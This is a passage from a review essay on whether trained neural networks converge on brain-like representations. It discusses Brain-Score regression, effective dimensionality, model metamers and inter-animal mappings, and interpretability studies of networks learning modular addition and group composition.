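In this fourth experiment, the monkeys looked at many points in each picture, which gave a map of the parts that made the cells fire. The cells responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany a face. In highly accurate networks, the units that best predicted these cells often responded strongly to the background. ImageNet labels often go with a typical setting, so a network can use the background to gain accuracy without becoming more similar to monkey visual cortex.

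Linsley and colleagues propose a remedy called the neural harmonizer, an extra term in the loss that penalises differences between two maps of each training picture. The first map, collected through an online game, shows which parts of the picture people find most useful for recognising the object. The second shows how strongly a small change at each point would affect the network's answer. Six networks trained this way predicted the cells' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network, with little or no loss of accuracy.

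The fourth set of recordings was small, with fewer than a hundred cells, all from parts of IT that respond most to faces, and 14 pictures per monkey. But the Brain-Score data show the same decline, which is a problem for the convergence claim. Higher accuracy on the same pictures is a harder task by Cao and Yamins's definition, so it should leave fewer solutions, yet the remaining ones became less like the brain. A defender can reasonably reply that labelling ImageNet pictures was never the monkey's task, but then "object recognition" is too loose a description of the task to predict what a network will learn. Besides making the task more specific, the harmonizer adds data on how people solve it.

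### Networks with little or no training

If a network with random weights predicts the cortex as well as a trained one, its score does not depend on any training task. Several groups have reported such networks, but they disagree about which areas the results apply to. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that random weights are enough for early areas if the network is complex enough, but not for later ones. This makes sense because early areas mostly detect edges and textures, which random filters also respond to. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) describes random-weight networks that scored above trained classifiers. However, an evolutionary search had chosen their architectures for similarity to the brain, so brain data had shaped their design.

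A recent claim about V1 shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network scored 0.053 for similarity to human V1 and a trained one scored 0.022. Leutenegger's *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) then reported that one pass through the training images lowered the similarity by 25 to 90 percent. Three months later, he added a correction to the top of the second paper saying that its central finding is not supported.

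In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to a step in preparing the data. The studies that found this advantage had measured how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, in the brain and in the network, and correlated the two sets of differences rather than using regression. In fMRI, each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) has its own average response, and together these averages form a profile common to all the pictures. If researchers leave that profile in the data, the measured differences between pictures mostly reflect the overall strength of the response to each picture, which in V1 depends on contrast. Response strength also dominates the measured differences in an untrained network, even more than in a trained one, so the untrained network appears to match V1.

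Removing the common profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset with eight people, prepared in the standard way, none of 28 variants of the analysis favoured the untrained network. With regression, the trained network was ahead in both datasets. But a baseline that recorded only the brightness and contrast in each part of the picture did better than every network, trained or not, so the comparison with V1 doesn't reveal much about the effect of learning.

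For higher areas, the evidence that training helps is stronger. That still leaves open why so many kinds of training help about equally.

### Effective dimensionality

One proposed explanation is that many kinds of training spread a network's activity over more directions, and that regression predicts visual cortex responses better from such activity. Researchers call the number of directions the activity's effective dimensionality.

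Suppose a layer has three units. Each picture produces three activities, which we can plot as a point in space, and many pictures give a cloud of points. If the units always rise and fall together, the cloud is a thin line, and the layer really encodes only one quantity. If they vary independently and equally, the cloud is a ball, and the layer encodes three. A standard calculation, principal component analysis, finds the cloud's longest direction, then the longest one at right angles to it, and so on. The variances λ₁, λ₂, … along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and

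effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

With variances of 1, 1 and 1, this gives 3² / 3 = 3. With 8, 1 and 1, it gives 10² / 66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along a single direction. In a large layer, the effective dimensionality depends on how fast the variances fall. For 100 directions, it is about 16 if the variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and about 2.5 if they fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

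Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks. Some networks were untrained, and the others had been trained on different tasks and images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. This relationship also held separately within supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks, and among layers at the same depth. It was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

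This result surprised many researchers, who had expected a good visual system to compress its input and discard whatever is irrelevant to recognition. The scores came from held-out pictures, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it.

### Why richness could raise scores whatever the mechanism

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose pictures vary in 100 independent and equally strong ways, and a cell responds to some weighted mixture of them. A regression on a network layer that encodes 10 directions chosen at random will explain, on average, 10 percent of the cell's variance. With 60 random directions, it will explain 60 percent. The second layer does better only because it encodes more directions and so is likely to capture more of what the cell responds to. The percentages would be the same even if every cell in the brain area responded to the same mixture.

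Elmoznino and Bonner use simulations to argue that a model can predict a brain area well for either of two reasons. It may encode just the right few properties, as most modellers hope, or it may encode so many that the right ones are probably among them.

Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected the same thing in their work on grid cells. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) had used path-integrating networks to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex by regression, and concluded from the high scores that the networks were excellent models of the area. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the scores rose by roughly the same amount each time effective dimensionality doubled. The same pattern later appeared in Elmoznino and Bonner's data on macaque IT and in Tuckute and colleagues' study of human auditory cortex. The entorhinal example is a useful warning because researchers have also examined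 such networks closely by other means. The work on target codes showed that high scores are compatible with grid cells that come from the chosen answer format and not from path integration.

As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the theory of Canatar and colleagues (2023), a network can predict another system well as long as its spectrum, the set of variances λ, has the right properties relative to that system, and the derivation assumes no shared mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that a network with enough parameters, data and computation will offer so many features that some combination of them can predict almost any recording, though they say this would be hard to prove.

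A correlation between richness and scores doesn't establish the conjecture, because better training could produce both. Effective dimensionality also can't be the whole cause of the scores. Rescaling a layer's activity so that the variances are all equal raises its effective dimensionality to the maximum but adds no information. An ordinary regression would adjust its weights and make the same predictions.

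Conwell and colleagues also found no relationship between effective dimensionality and brain predictivity across trained networks of many different architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the measure isn't comparable across architectures, because design details such as normalisation change the variances. They also point out that Conwell and colleagues did not average each feature over the picture before computing it. The reply is plausible, but it limits the finding to networks with similar architectures. Effective dimensionality may explain why some layers of similar convolutional networks predict IT better than others, but we still need to explain why a convolutional network and a transformer predict it almost equally well.

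### The reply that the cortex is rich too

If the cortex uses many dimensions, a network that also uses many is more like the cortex and should score higher in the regression. Elmoznino and Bonner give a reason a brain might need many dimensions. They took 50 categories that their networks had never seen, averaged each network's activity over 50 pictures per category, and assigned new pictures to the category with the nearest average. Networks with higher effective dimensionality made fewer mistakes.

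Geometry helps explain this. Suppose the pictures in a category lie at distance 1 from its average, in random directions. Only the spread along the line between two categories' averages affects how easily they can be told apart, and in D dimensions this spread is typically 1/√D. It is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.1 in 100, so categories overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. An animal that keeps meeting new kinds of objects would benefit from this more than a network that only sorts pictures into the same thousand categories.

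*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* reports that in large recordings from mouse V1, the explained variance keeps growing as more dimensions are included. The variance each dimension adds also shrinks fast enough to keep the code robust to noise. According to one theory, the slowest decline that keeps a code robust is about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the variances in Elmoznino and Bonner's best networks decline at close to this rate.

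Elmoznino and Bonner do not claim to have measured the dimensionality of primate cortex. Under their theory, rich networks should predict the brain better even if the brain's code is simple. They propose that researchers could settle this by using a rich network to design pictures that vary in as many independent ways as possible, showing them to an animal, and checking whether the dimensionality of its responses keeps rising with the network's or levels off. Even then, variance would be an imperfect guide to what a code is for. *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that networks can represent some features much more weakly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance.

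Rich activity in the visual cortex would justify the networks' prediction scores, but we still couldn't infer the brain's training task from them, because recognition, self-supervision and other objectives all produce rich activity. To identify the task, researchers need tests that a rich but wrong network would fail, such as the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues recommend.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) suggests another reason for the near-tie. Chen and Bonner looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. These shared dimensions were also the most similar to human brain activity, and fewer than ten per network preserved most of that network's similarity to the brain. They measured overall similarity between representations, which depends less on the small dimensions that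 can help a regression. If this is right, the networks tie because they have converged on part of the same representation. Object recognition would not be the cause of this convergence, because networks trained for other purposes share it too.

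## Visual cortex: what stricter comparisons find

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) that even a perfect regression score could not show that a network and the visual system share a mechanism. In an example they take from Guest and Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the reading on a mechanical clock, although the two work in entirely different ways. They want researchers to rely instead on controlled experiments that change one property of the pictures at a time and check whether networks and people react in the same way.

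### Features that go together in photographs

One of their examples is a network that matches a monkey's cortex even though it classifies pictures by an artificial cue. Dujmović and colleagues took pictures that monkeys had seen during recordings from IT and added a small patch of pixels to each, in a position that depended on the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patch instead of the object. The researchers then checked whether the categories that evoked similar activity in the network also did so in IT. When they placed the patches close together for categories that evoke similar responses in IT, the network matched IT about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. The match was worse with other placements.

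Regression had a similar problem. In then-unpublished work, the same group found that the network predicted IT responses much better when the pictures contained the patches, wherever the patches appeared. A patch reveals the category, and the category alone predicts part of a cell's response.

The other example concerns texture. Geirhos and colleagues made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People say it is a cat. A network trained on natural photographs gave "elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and its top three answers, which totaled 99.9 percent, did not include "cat". CORnet-S, the network with the high Brain-Score, also classifies mostly by texture. In ordinary photographs an elephant's skin comes with an elephant's shape, so units that respond to texture can predict cells that respond to shape. Separating the two requires a specially made picture, such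 as the cat with elephant skin.

Bowers and colleagues list many more failures. For example, people who have learned to identify a figure made of lines rarely confuse it with one in which a line has moved from above its neighbour to below it, but networks do, even after training on such relations. Human-like behaviour doesn't guarantee a high score either. PredNet, a network that reproduces some human visual illusions, ranked 177th out of 216 models on Brain-Score.

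They also question whether what a system does well shows what evolution selected it for. Lehman and Stanley bred virtual robots in two ways, keeping either those that walked furthest or those that behaved least like the others. The robots bred for novelty ended up walking further.

### The replies

Geirhos and Wichmann, who both worked on the cat–elephant picture, wrote one of the replies with Kornblith, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023). They agree that some claims about networks as the "best models" of vision were exaggerated, and they accept many of the failures, but they think these show only the state of networks at one time. Some newer networks match or beat people at recognising distorted images, and some now rely on shape about as much as people do. They also point out that many of the psychological tests have no successful rival model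 that can take a photograph as input, and that a model that can't is harder to prove wrong.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), including Martin Schrimpf, one of the creators of Brain-Score, are less conciliatory in *Let's move forward*. They object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering alternatives, and that explaining one phenomenon at a time fragments the field. They plan to add more comparisons between models and people to Brain-Score.

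More tests will help only if Brain-Score reports their results separately. Brain-Score already included an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, but averaging the results across conditions hid the effect of the change, as Bowers and colleagues had noted. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues agree that networks will play an important role in modelling vision. Disagreements remain about what models are for and how to evaluate them.

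Whether some future network will model vision well is a separate question from whether the task determines the solution. Even in defending network models of vision, Wichmann and colleagues are not surprised that networks trained to recognise static images fail the psychological tests, and they expect that success may require radically different training. If so, recognition can't be what gives human vision these properties. Better training data may not be enough either. Malhotra and colleagues took a network that had already learned to rely on shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers and taught it new figures. The network still classified the figures by a coloured segment or patch when it could, while people used the shape.

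### Pictures that only the network confuses

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded the activity f(x) that a photograph x produced at some stage of a network. Then they took an image of random noise, x′, and adjusted its pixels in small steps, keeping the network's weights fixed, until f(x′) was almost the same as f(x). All later stages then respond almost identically too, because all their input comes through this stage.

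A metamer shows what the network has discarded. If a stage kept only the average brightness of a picture, a plain grey square could be a metamer of a photograph of a dog. If a network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should still see a dog in a metamer of that photograph.

Volunteers sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They had little trouble with metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of standard networks, and many of these looked like noise. This happened with all ten, including one that had ranked first for neural predictivity, and with four self-supervised networks. Training on images that discourage the use of texture made no difference, so reliance on texture does not explain the result.

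Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognise were mostly those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences because the task requires it to, and others that only that network ignores. This is evidence against strong universality, since the task seems to determine only part of what a network discards.

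Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks. In this procedure, a program finds tiny changes to each training picture that would make the network misclassify it, and the network has to learn to classify the changed pictures correctly. A network that can do this can also classify the originals, so the task is harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, and the result fits their contravariance principle. But among 25 networks with adversarial training, those that resisted such changes better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Changing the architecture while keeping the task the same also helped. When the researchers blurred a network's internal maps before shrinking them, metamers from its middle stages became much easier to recognise.

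The metamer test can distinguish networks that regression-based scores cannot. Across 26 networks, regression-based scores were fairly similar, while the recognisability of metamers varied widely, and the two measures were not significantly correlated for any visual area. But the test can only rule models out, because a network that copied its input unchanged would pass without explaining anything about vision.

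Nobody can make metamers for a human brain, because that would require access to all its responses. So it remains possible that people are also insensitive to some differences between stimuli in ways peculiar to them, which would make the networks' peculiarities less of a failing. Feather and colleagues think this unlikely to be the whole explanation, since changes in training and architecture reduced the networks' peculiarities.

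### The mapping between two animals

Researchers can measure how much brain responses differ between animals and use this to decide how flexible a regression between model and brain should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. Comparisons between a model and an animal may use only these functions, so a good model's responses should match an animal's as well as another animal's do.

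A mapping can be too strict, as when it pairs individual cells although no two animals have the same set. It can also be so flexible that it converts activity in one brain area into activity in another. Thobani and colleagues rate a mapping by

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average mismatch between the same area in different animals, and b is the average mismatch between different areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, then s is 0.75. Suppose a stricter mapping raises a to 0.7 and b to 0.9. Everything now looks different from everything else, and s falls to 0.22. A stricter mapping can therefore be worse at telling brain areas apart.

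They first tried this on networks that differed only in their seeds and the order of the training pictures. At every layer, a linear formula mapped the units' summed inputs in one network to those in the other very well. It worked only moderately for the units' outputs, because the activation function that turns input into output distorts the linear relationship. The best mapping undid the activation function, applied a linear formula and then applied the function again. Matching individual units did much worse. Under Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, the units of two networks must correspond if linear formulas work on both sides of a layer of ReLUs. Here the formulas worked well only for the inputs, and the units, which used a smooth relative of the ReLU, did not pair off well, even though the networks had the same task and architecture.

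In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the new mapping again predicted other animals' responses best. For human fMRI data, ordinary linear regression did best, perhaps because the measurements are too coarse for the activation function to matter.

For a network to pass for another animal, the mapping also has to work in both directions, and this two-way requirement turned out to matter more than strictness. Suppose a network contains every feature in a brain area plus a thousand irrelevant ones. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, because the regression can give the extra features zero weight, but the brain area can't predict those extra features.

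Thobani and colleagues tested this on topographic networks, which have an extra term in their loss that makes neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the cortex do. Networks with and without this term scored almost equally at predicting human brain responses. When brain responses were used to predict the networks, the scores differed more, and networks with an intermediate weight on the spatial term scored highest. The reverse direction also helped separate convolutional networks from transformers. So the method distinguishes networks that one-way regression could not, and in the topographic case the difference came from a constraint other than the visual task. However, experimenters record only some of a brain's cells, which could make the scores understate how well the brain predicts a network.

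### Limiting the number of units

Yerxa and colleagues predicted neurons from network units, as is usual, but limited how many units could help predict each neuron. Ordinary regression would give the same score to a network in which a single unit closely matches a neuron and to one in which the same information is spread across the whole layer. They therefore used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, adjusted it until only k units remained, and refitted the regression with those units. They varied k from 5 to 1,000.

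The trained networks stood out more clearly from the one with random weights when each could use only a few units per neuron. In V1, the random network came close to a network trained on object recognition only when it could use hundreds of units per neuron. In V2, the networks differed mainly in how much the first few units contributed, and additional units helped each network about equally. Limiting the number of units therefore helps separate the effects of training from those of architecture, a distinction that ordinary regression can hide. The comparison involved only a few networks of one basic design, so it does not show that one kind of training leads to the brain's solution.

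Brains themselves might also fail such a test. When Thobani and colleagues used a similar penalty to map one person's fMRI responses onto another's, the predictions got worse and brain areas became harder to tell apart. The same may not be true of single neurons, because each voxel combines the activity of many cells. But researchers should check that a sparse mapping works between two animals before they count its failure against a network.

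### Recovering a known network from its answers

Han and colleagues had shown that regression sometimes identifies the wrong network even when the recordings are noiseless. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a similar check with realistic noise, using human judgements instead of brain recordings. In the task they simulated, a person sees three pictures and chooses the odd one out. A network can do this task by finding the two pictures that produce the most similar activity in it and choosing the third.

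Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks' activity to 4.5 million human choices. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices that were as random as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted new artificial choices best.

With a few thousand simulated choices, the procedure identified the right network less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. With 4.2 million choices, it was still right less than 80 percent of the time. The errors were systematic. The procedure often picked a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, when another network had generated the data. Giving every network the same number of features did not help.

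Avitan and Golan also enlarged the set to 30 networks and checked only whether the best-fitting network had the same kind of training as the true source (with labels, without labels or with captions). Even with 4.2 million choices, it did just 73.7 percent of the time. Reverse inference from the best fit to the training objective would therefore have been wrong in about a quarter of cases, even though the candidates included the true source, which they never do when the data come from a brain.

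Less flexible mappings identified the source more reliably but predicted human choices less well. This seems to contradict Thobani and colleagues, who deny an inherent trade-off between prediction and specificity. But they mostly measured whether a mapping can tell one brain area or layer from another, which is easier than telling apart the final layers of 20 capable networks. Avitan and Golan also caution that their own figures may not apply to neural recordings, which contain many continuous measurements instead of single choices.

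### What vision models have in common

Despite the failures of regression, there is evidence that networks and brains have something in common. Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions shared by many networks were also the most similar to human brain activity. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Bonner co-authored, examined what such dimensions contain and which design choices produce them.

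They showed 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs, covering 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activity of each network's second-to-last layer. A program then extracted 50 dimensions per network from the similarities between the photographs' activity patterns. Each dimension is a list w with one number, zero or higher, for every photograph. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for things of a certain colour.

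To measure how widely a dimension is shared, Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one. They then averaged

cos²(w, w′) = (w · w′)² / (‖w‖² ‖w′‖²)

over a dimension's partners w′ in the other 161 networks, and corrected for chance. The measure is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive value in both. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, and others scored almost zero. Even repeated analyses of a single network agree only to about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached roughly two thirds of the possible score.

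Volunteers judged what the photographs with the highest values on each dimension had in common. They found no pattern in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning.

Networks with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from IT in two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. Mahner and colleagues then split each network's dimensions into the 25 most shared and the 25 least shared, and the more shared half predicted IT significantly better. That half was also better at predicting which of three pictures people choose as the odd one out. It was right 42 percent of the time, against 37 percent for the less shared half and 33 percent for guessing. The gain is small, given that people agree with one another about two thirds of the time.

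Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for the shared dimensions. Architecture, network size and ImageNet accuracy had no reliable effect on how many a network had. Training was necessary, since untrained networks scored close to zero. The training task also mattered. The best test of its influence compared 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures, and the type of task explained about 60 percent of the variation in their scores. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise had the least. All 23 scored low compared with the full set of 162 networks, probably because their training was narrow. Most of the 162 were trained on tasks that people find useful, so some of the agreement may reflect what researchers choose to train networks for.

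These networks share part of a representation, but the evidence doesn't show that they share an algorithm. The measure compares which photographs a layer groups together and leaves out the steps that produce the grouping. A convolutional network and a transformer can both end up with a dimension for animals, although they process pictures differently. The networks' representations also overlap only partly, because the less shared dimensions contributed about as much to each network's pattern of similarities as the more shared ones. Two networks that group natural photographs alike may still treat very different sets of unnatural pictures as the same, as the metamers showed.

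## Modular addition and group composition: how many algorithms?

Researchers compare vision networks by indirect measures because the networks are too large for anyone to work out every step of their computation. Networks that learn modular addition are small enough to analyze completely. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by some number p, so 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7. Researchers can test all p² possible inputs, and they can read the algorithm from the weights. Even so, they have disagreed about how many algorithms these networks learn.

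### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and showed it 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network soon got these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could also answer the rest. (Researchers call this delayed success grokking.) For each of a few frequencies f, which are whole numbers, the trained network does the following:

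1. It turns a and b into the angles 2πfa/p and 2πfb/p, and stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. It adds the angles, using the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p).

If a + b and c differ by exactly p, the angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, just as if they were equal. The circle therefore takes care of starting again from zero. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the scores are:

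| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| f = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score highest are different at each frequency. Modulo 113, frequency 1 alone would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a network needs several frequencies to separate them clearly. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

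A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the actual scores with this sum reduced the error on new pairs. Deleting the five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

### The pizza

Step 2 requires multiplying a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. A transformer can do this in its attention step, where it uses the inputs to calculate how much weight to give each one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced these weights with constants, so the network could only add the vectors for a and b and pass the sum to ReLUs. It still learned to add modulo 59 without mistakes, but with a different algorithm. They named the new algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

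The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, at a distance from the centre of

|cos(πf(a − b)/p)|

and all pairs with the same sum have their averages on the same line through the centre. Modulo 7, the pairs (1, 1), (4, 5), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all sum to 2. At frequency 1 their averages lie on one line, at distances of 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The network therefore only has to find out which line the average is closest to, as if it were checking which slice of a pizza an olive lies on.

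ReLUs can do this without multiplying. Two of them together give an absolute value, since one passes on x when it is positive and the other passes on −x when x is negative. The average lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, and the network has to double this angle. It can do so because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(πf(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

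which is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. For a = 3 and b = 6, the correct answer still comes first, but its score is only 0.22. When a = b, the length is 1 and the two algorithms give the same scores. Pizza networks also use several frequencies, which helps with the weak pairs. At frequency 2, the average for 3 and 6 has a length of 0.90.

The score of the correct answer should depend on a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. A small change to the vector for a should also have the same effect in a pizza network as the same change to the vector for b, because only their sum matters. In a clock network the effects should differ, because the two vectors are multiplied together. Zhong and colleagues measured both differences. On a scale where 1 means that the effects of the two changes point in the same direction, the network with constant attention scored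 0.99 and an ordinary transformer 0.33. When they deleted everything but one circle from the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 percent, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. An ordinary transformer treated the same way showed no such dependence.

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. One-layer networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, and the change between them was fairly abrupt. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the rest of the network more powerful but adds little to the power of attention. Some networks may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at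 others. So here the type of attention and the width determine which algorithm a network learns, even though the task is the same.

These results apply only to networks whose vectors for the numbers form clean circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met a strict criterion for this. In some of the others, the vectors formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

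### From adding numbers to combining shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and every shuffle can be undone. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group. These shuffles form the group S5, and the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with modular addition form another, called a cyclic group. In S5, unlike in modular addition, changing the order can change the result.

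Chughtai and colleagues asked whether the clock is a special case of an algorithm for all groups. They used group representations, which assign to each element g a matrix ρ(g) such that

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

where ab is the combination of a and b. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane, and each frequency gives a different irreducible representation. S5 has seven, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to every shuffle. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number, and the "standard" one uses matrices with four rows and columns.

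In the algorithm they proposed, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), which is the clock's score apart from the factor of 2.

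They tested this on a network with one hidden layer trained on S5. The traces of the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. When they kept only this part of the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. In the hidden units associated with the standard representation, the matrix for the product ab accounted for only 11 percent of the variance, while those for a and b separately accounted for 77 percent. Yet deleting the product's part made the network worse than guessing, and deleting the parts for a and b had no effect.

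Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups with two architectures, and repeated the S5 training with 50 seeds. All the networks they analysed seemed to use the algorithm, but with different representations. Most of the S5 networks used two representations, typically sign and standard. Others used more or different ones, but none used the six-dimensional representation. Networks also learned the representations in different orders, and transformers used fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more weights. The researchers took the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the varying representations as evidence against strong universality.

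### The same networks, explained by cosets

Even the shared algorithm is disputed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the S5 experiment and concluded that the networks combine the answers to simple questions about where cards end up, and that they multiply matrices only in the trivial case of the sign.

One such question is whether two shuffles in a row move the card in position 1 to position 5. Say the first shuffle moves that card to position k, and the second shuffle moves whatever card is in position m to position 5. The answer is yes exactly when k = m. A hidden unit can check this by adding two numbers:

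| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if this is k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution if this is m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total is zero only if k and m are the same. A ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative, so a second unit with all signs reversed is active in those cases. Whenever either unit is active, the answer is no, and the network lowers the scores of all the shuffles that would move card 1 to position 5. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their answers identify the shuffle.

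The shuffles that move card 1 to position 5 form a coset, the set we get by combining every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside S5) with one fixed shuffle. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to almost every hidden unit were nearly constant within the cosets of some subgroup. When they removed the units without this property from the S5 networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128.

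They also predicted that if pairs of ReLUs are standing in for an absolute value, replacing each ReLU in a trained network with an absolute value would improve the network. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. When they made the replacement, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Most changes of this kind damage a network, so the improvement is strong evidence for their account.

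The matrix account fit so well because the same evidence would appear in a network that stores the 25 answers for a shuffle and never multiplies matrices. Written as five-by-five tables of ones and zeros, the answers form a representation, because multiplying the tables for two shuffles gives the table for their combination. A change of coordinates splits this representation into the standard one and a constant, so anyone who looks for the standard matrices in such a network will find them. The scores match for a similar reason. If a network scores each answer c by counting the cards that c and the correct answer put in the same position, that count always equals the trace from the standard representation plus 1. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link and conclude that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts.

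The choice of account also affects how similar the networks seem. For one subgroup with ten elements, Stander and colleagues found units that behaved identically but belonged to different representations in different runs. These are different circuits if we classify them by representation, but the same circuit if we classify them by coset. Some of the variation that told against strong universality may therefore come from how circuits are classified. But coset structure and reliance on a single representation often occur together. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) analyses functions that are constant on cosets and also consist of entries from a single irreducible representation.

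### One template for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, and the answer, 10, is the only number in that range that belongs to both cosets.

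This works for 91 because 91 is 7 times 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie next to each other on the circle for a given frequency. Modulo 7, frequency 1 puts the numbers on the circle in their usual order, so the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. Frequency 2 puts them in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. At each frequency, these neighbours score 0.62 in the table of clock scores. Only 2 gets a high score at both frequencies, which makes it the overlap of two approximate cosets.

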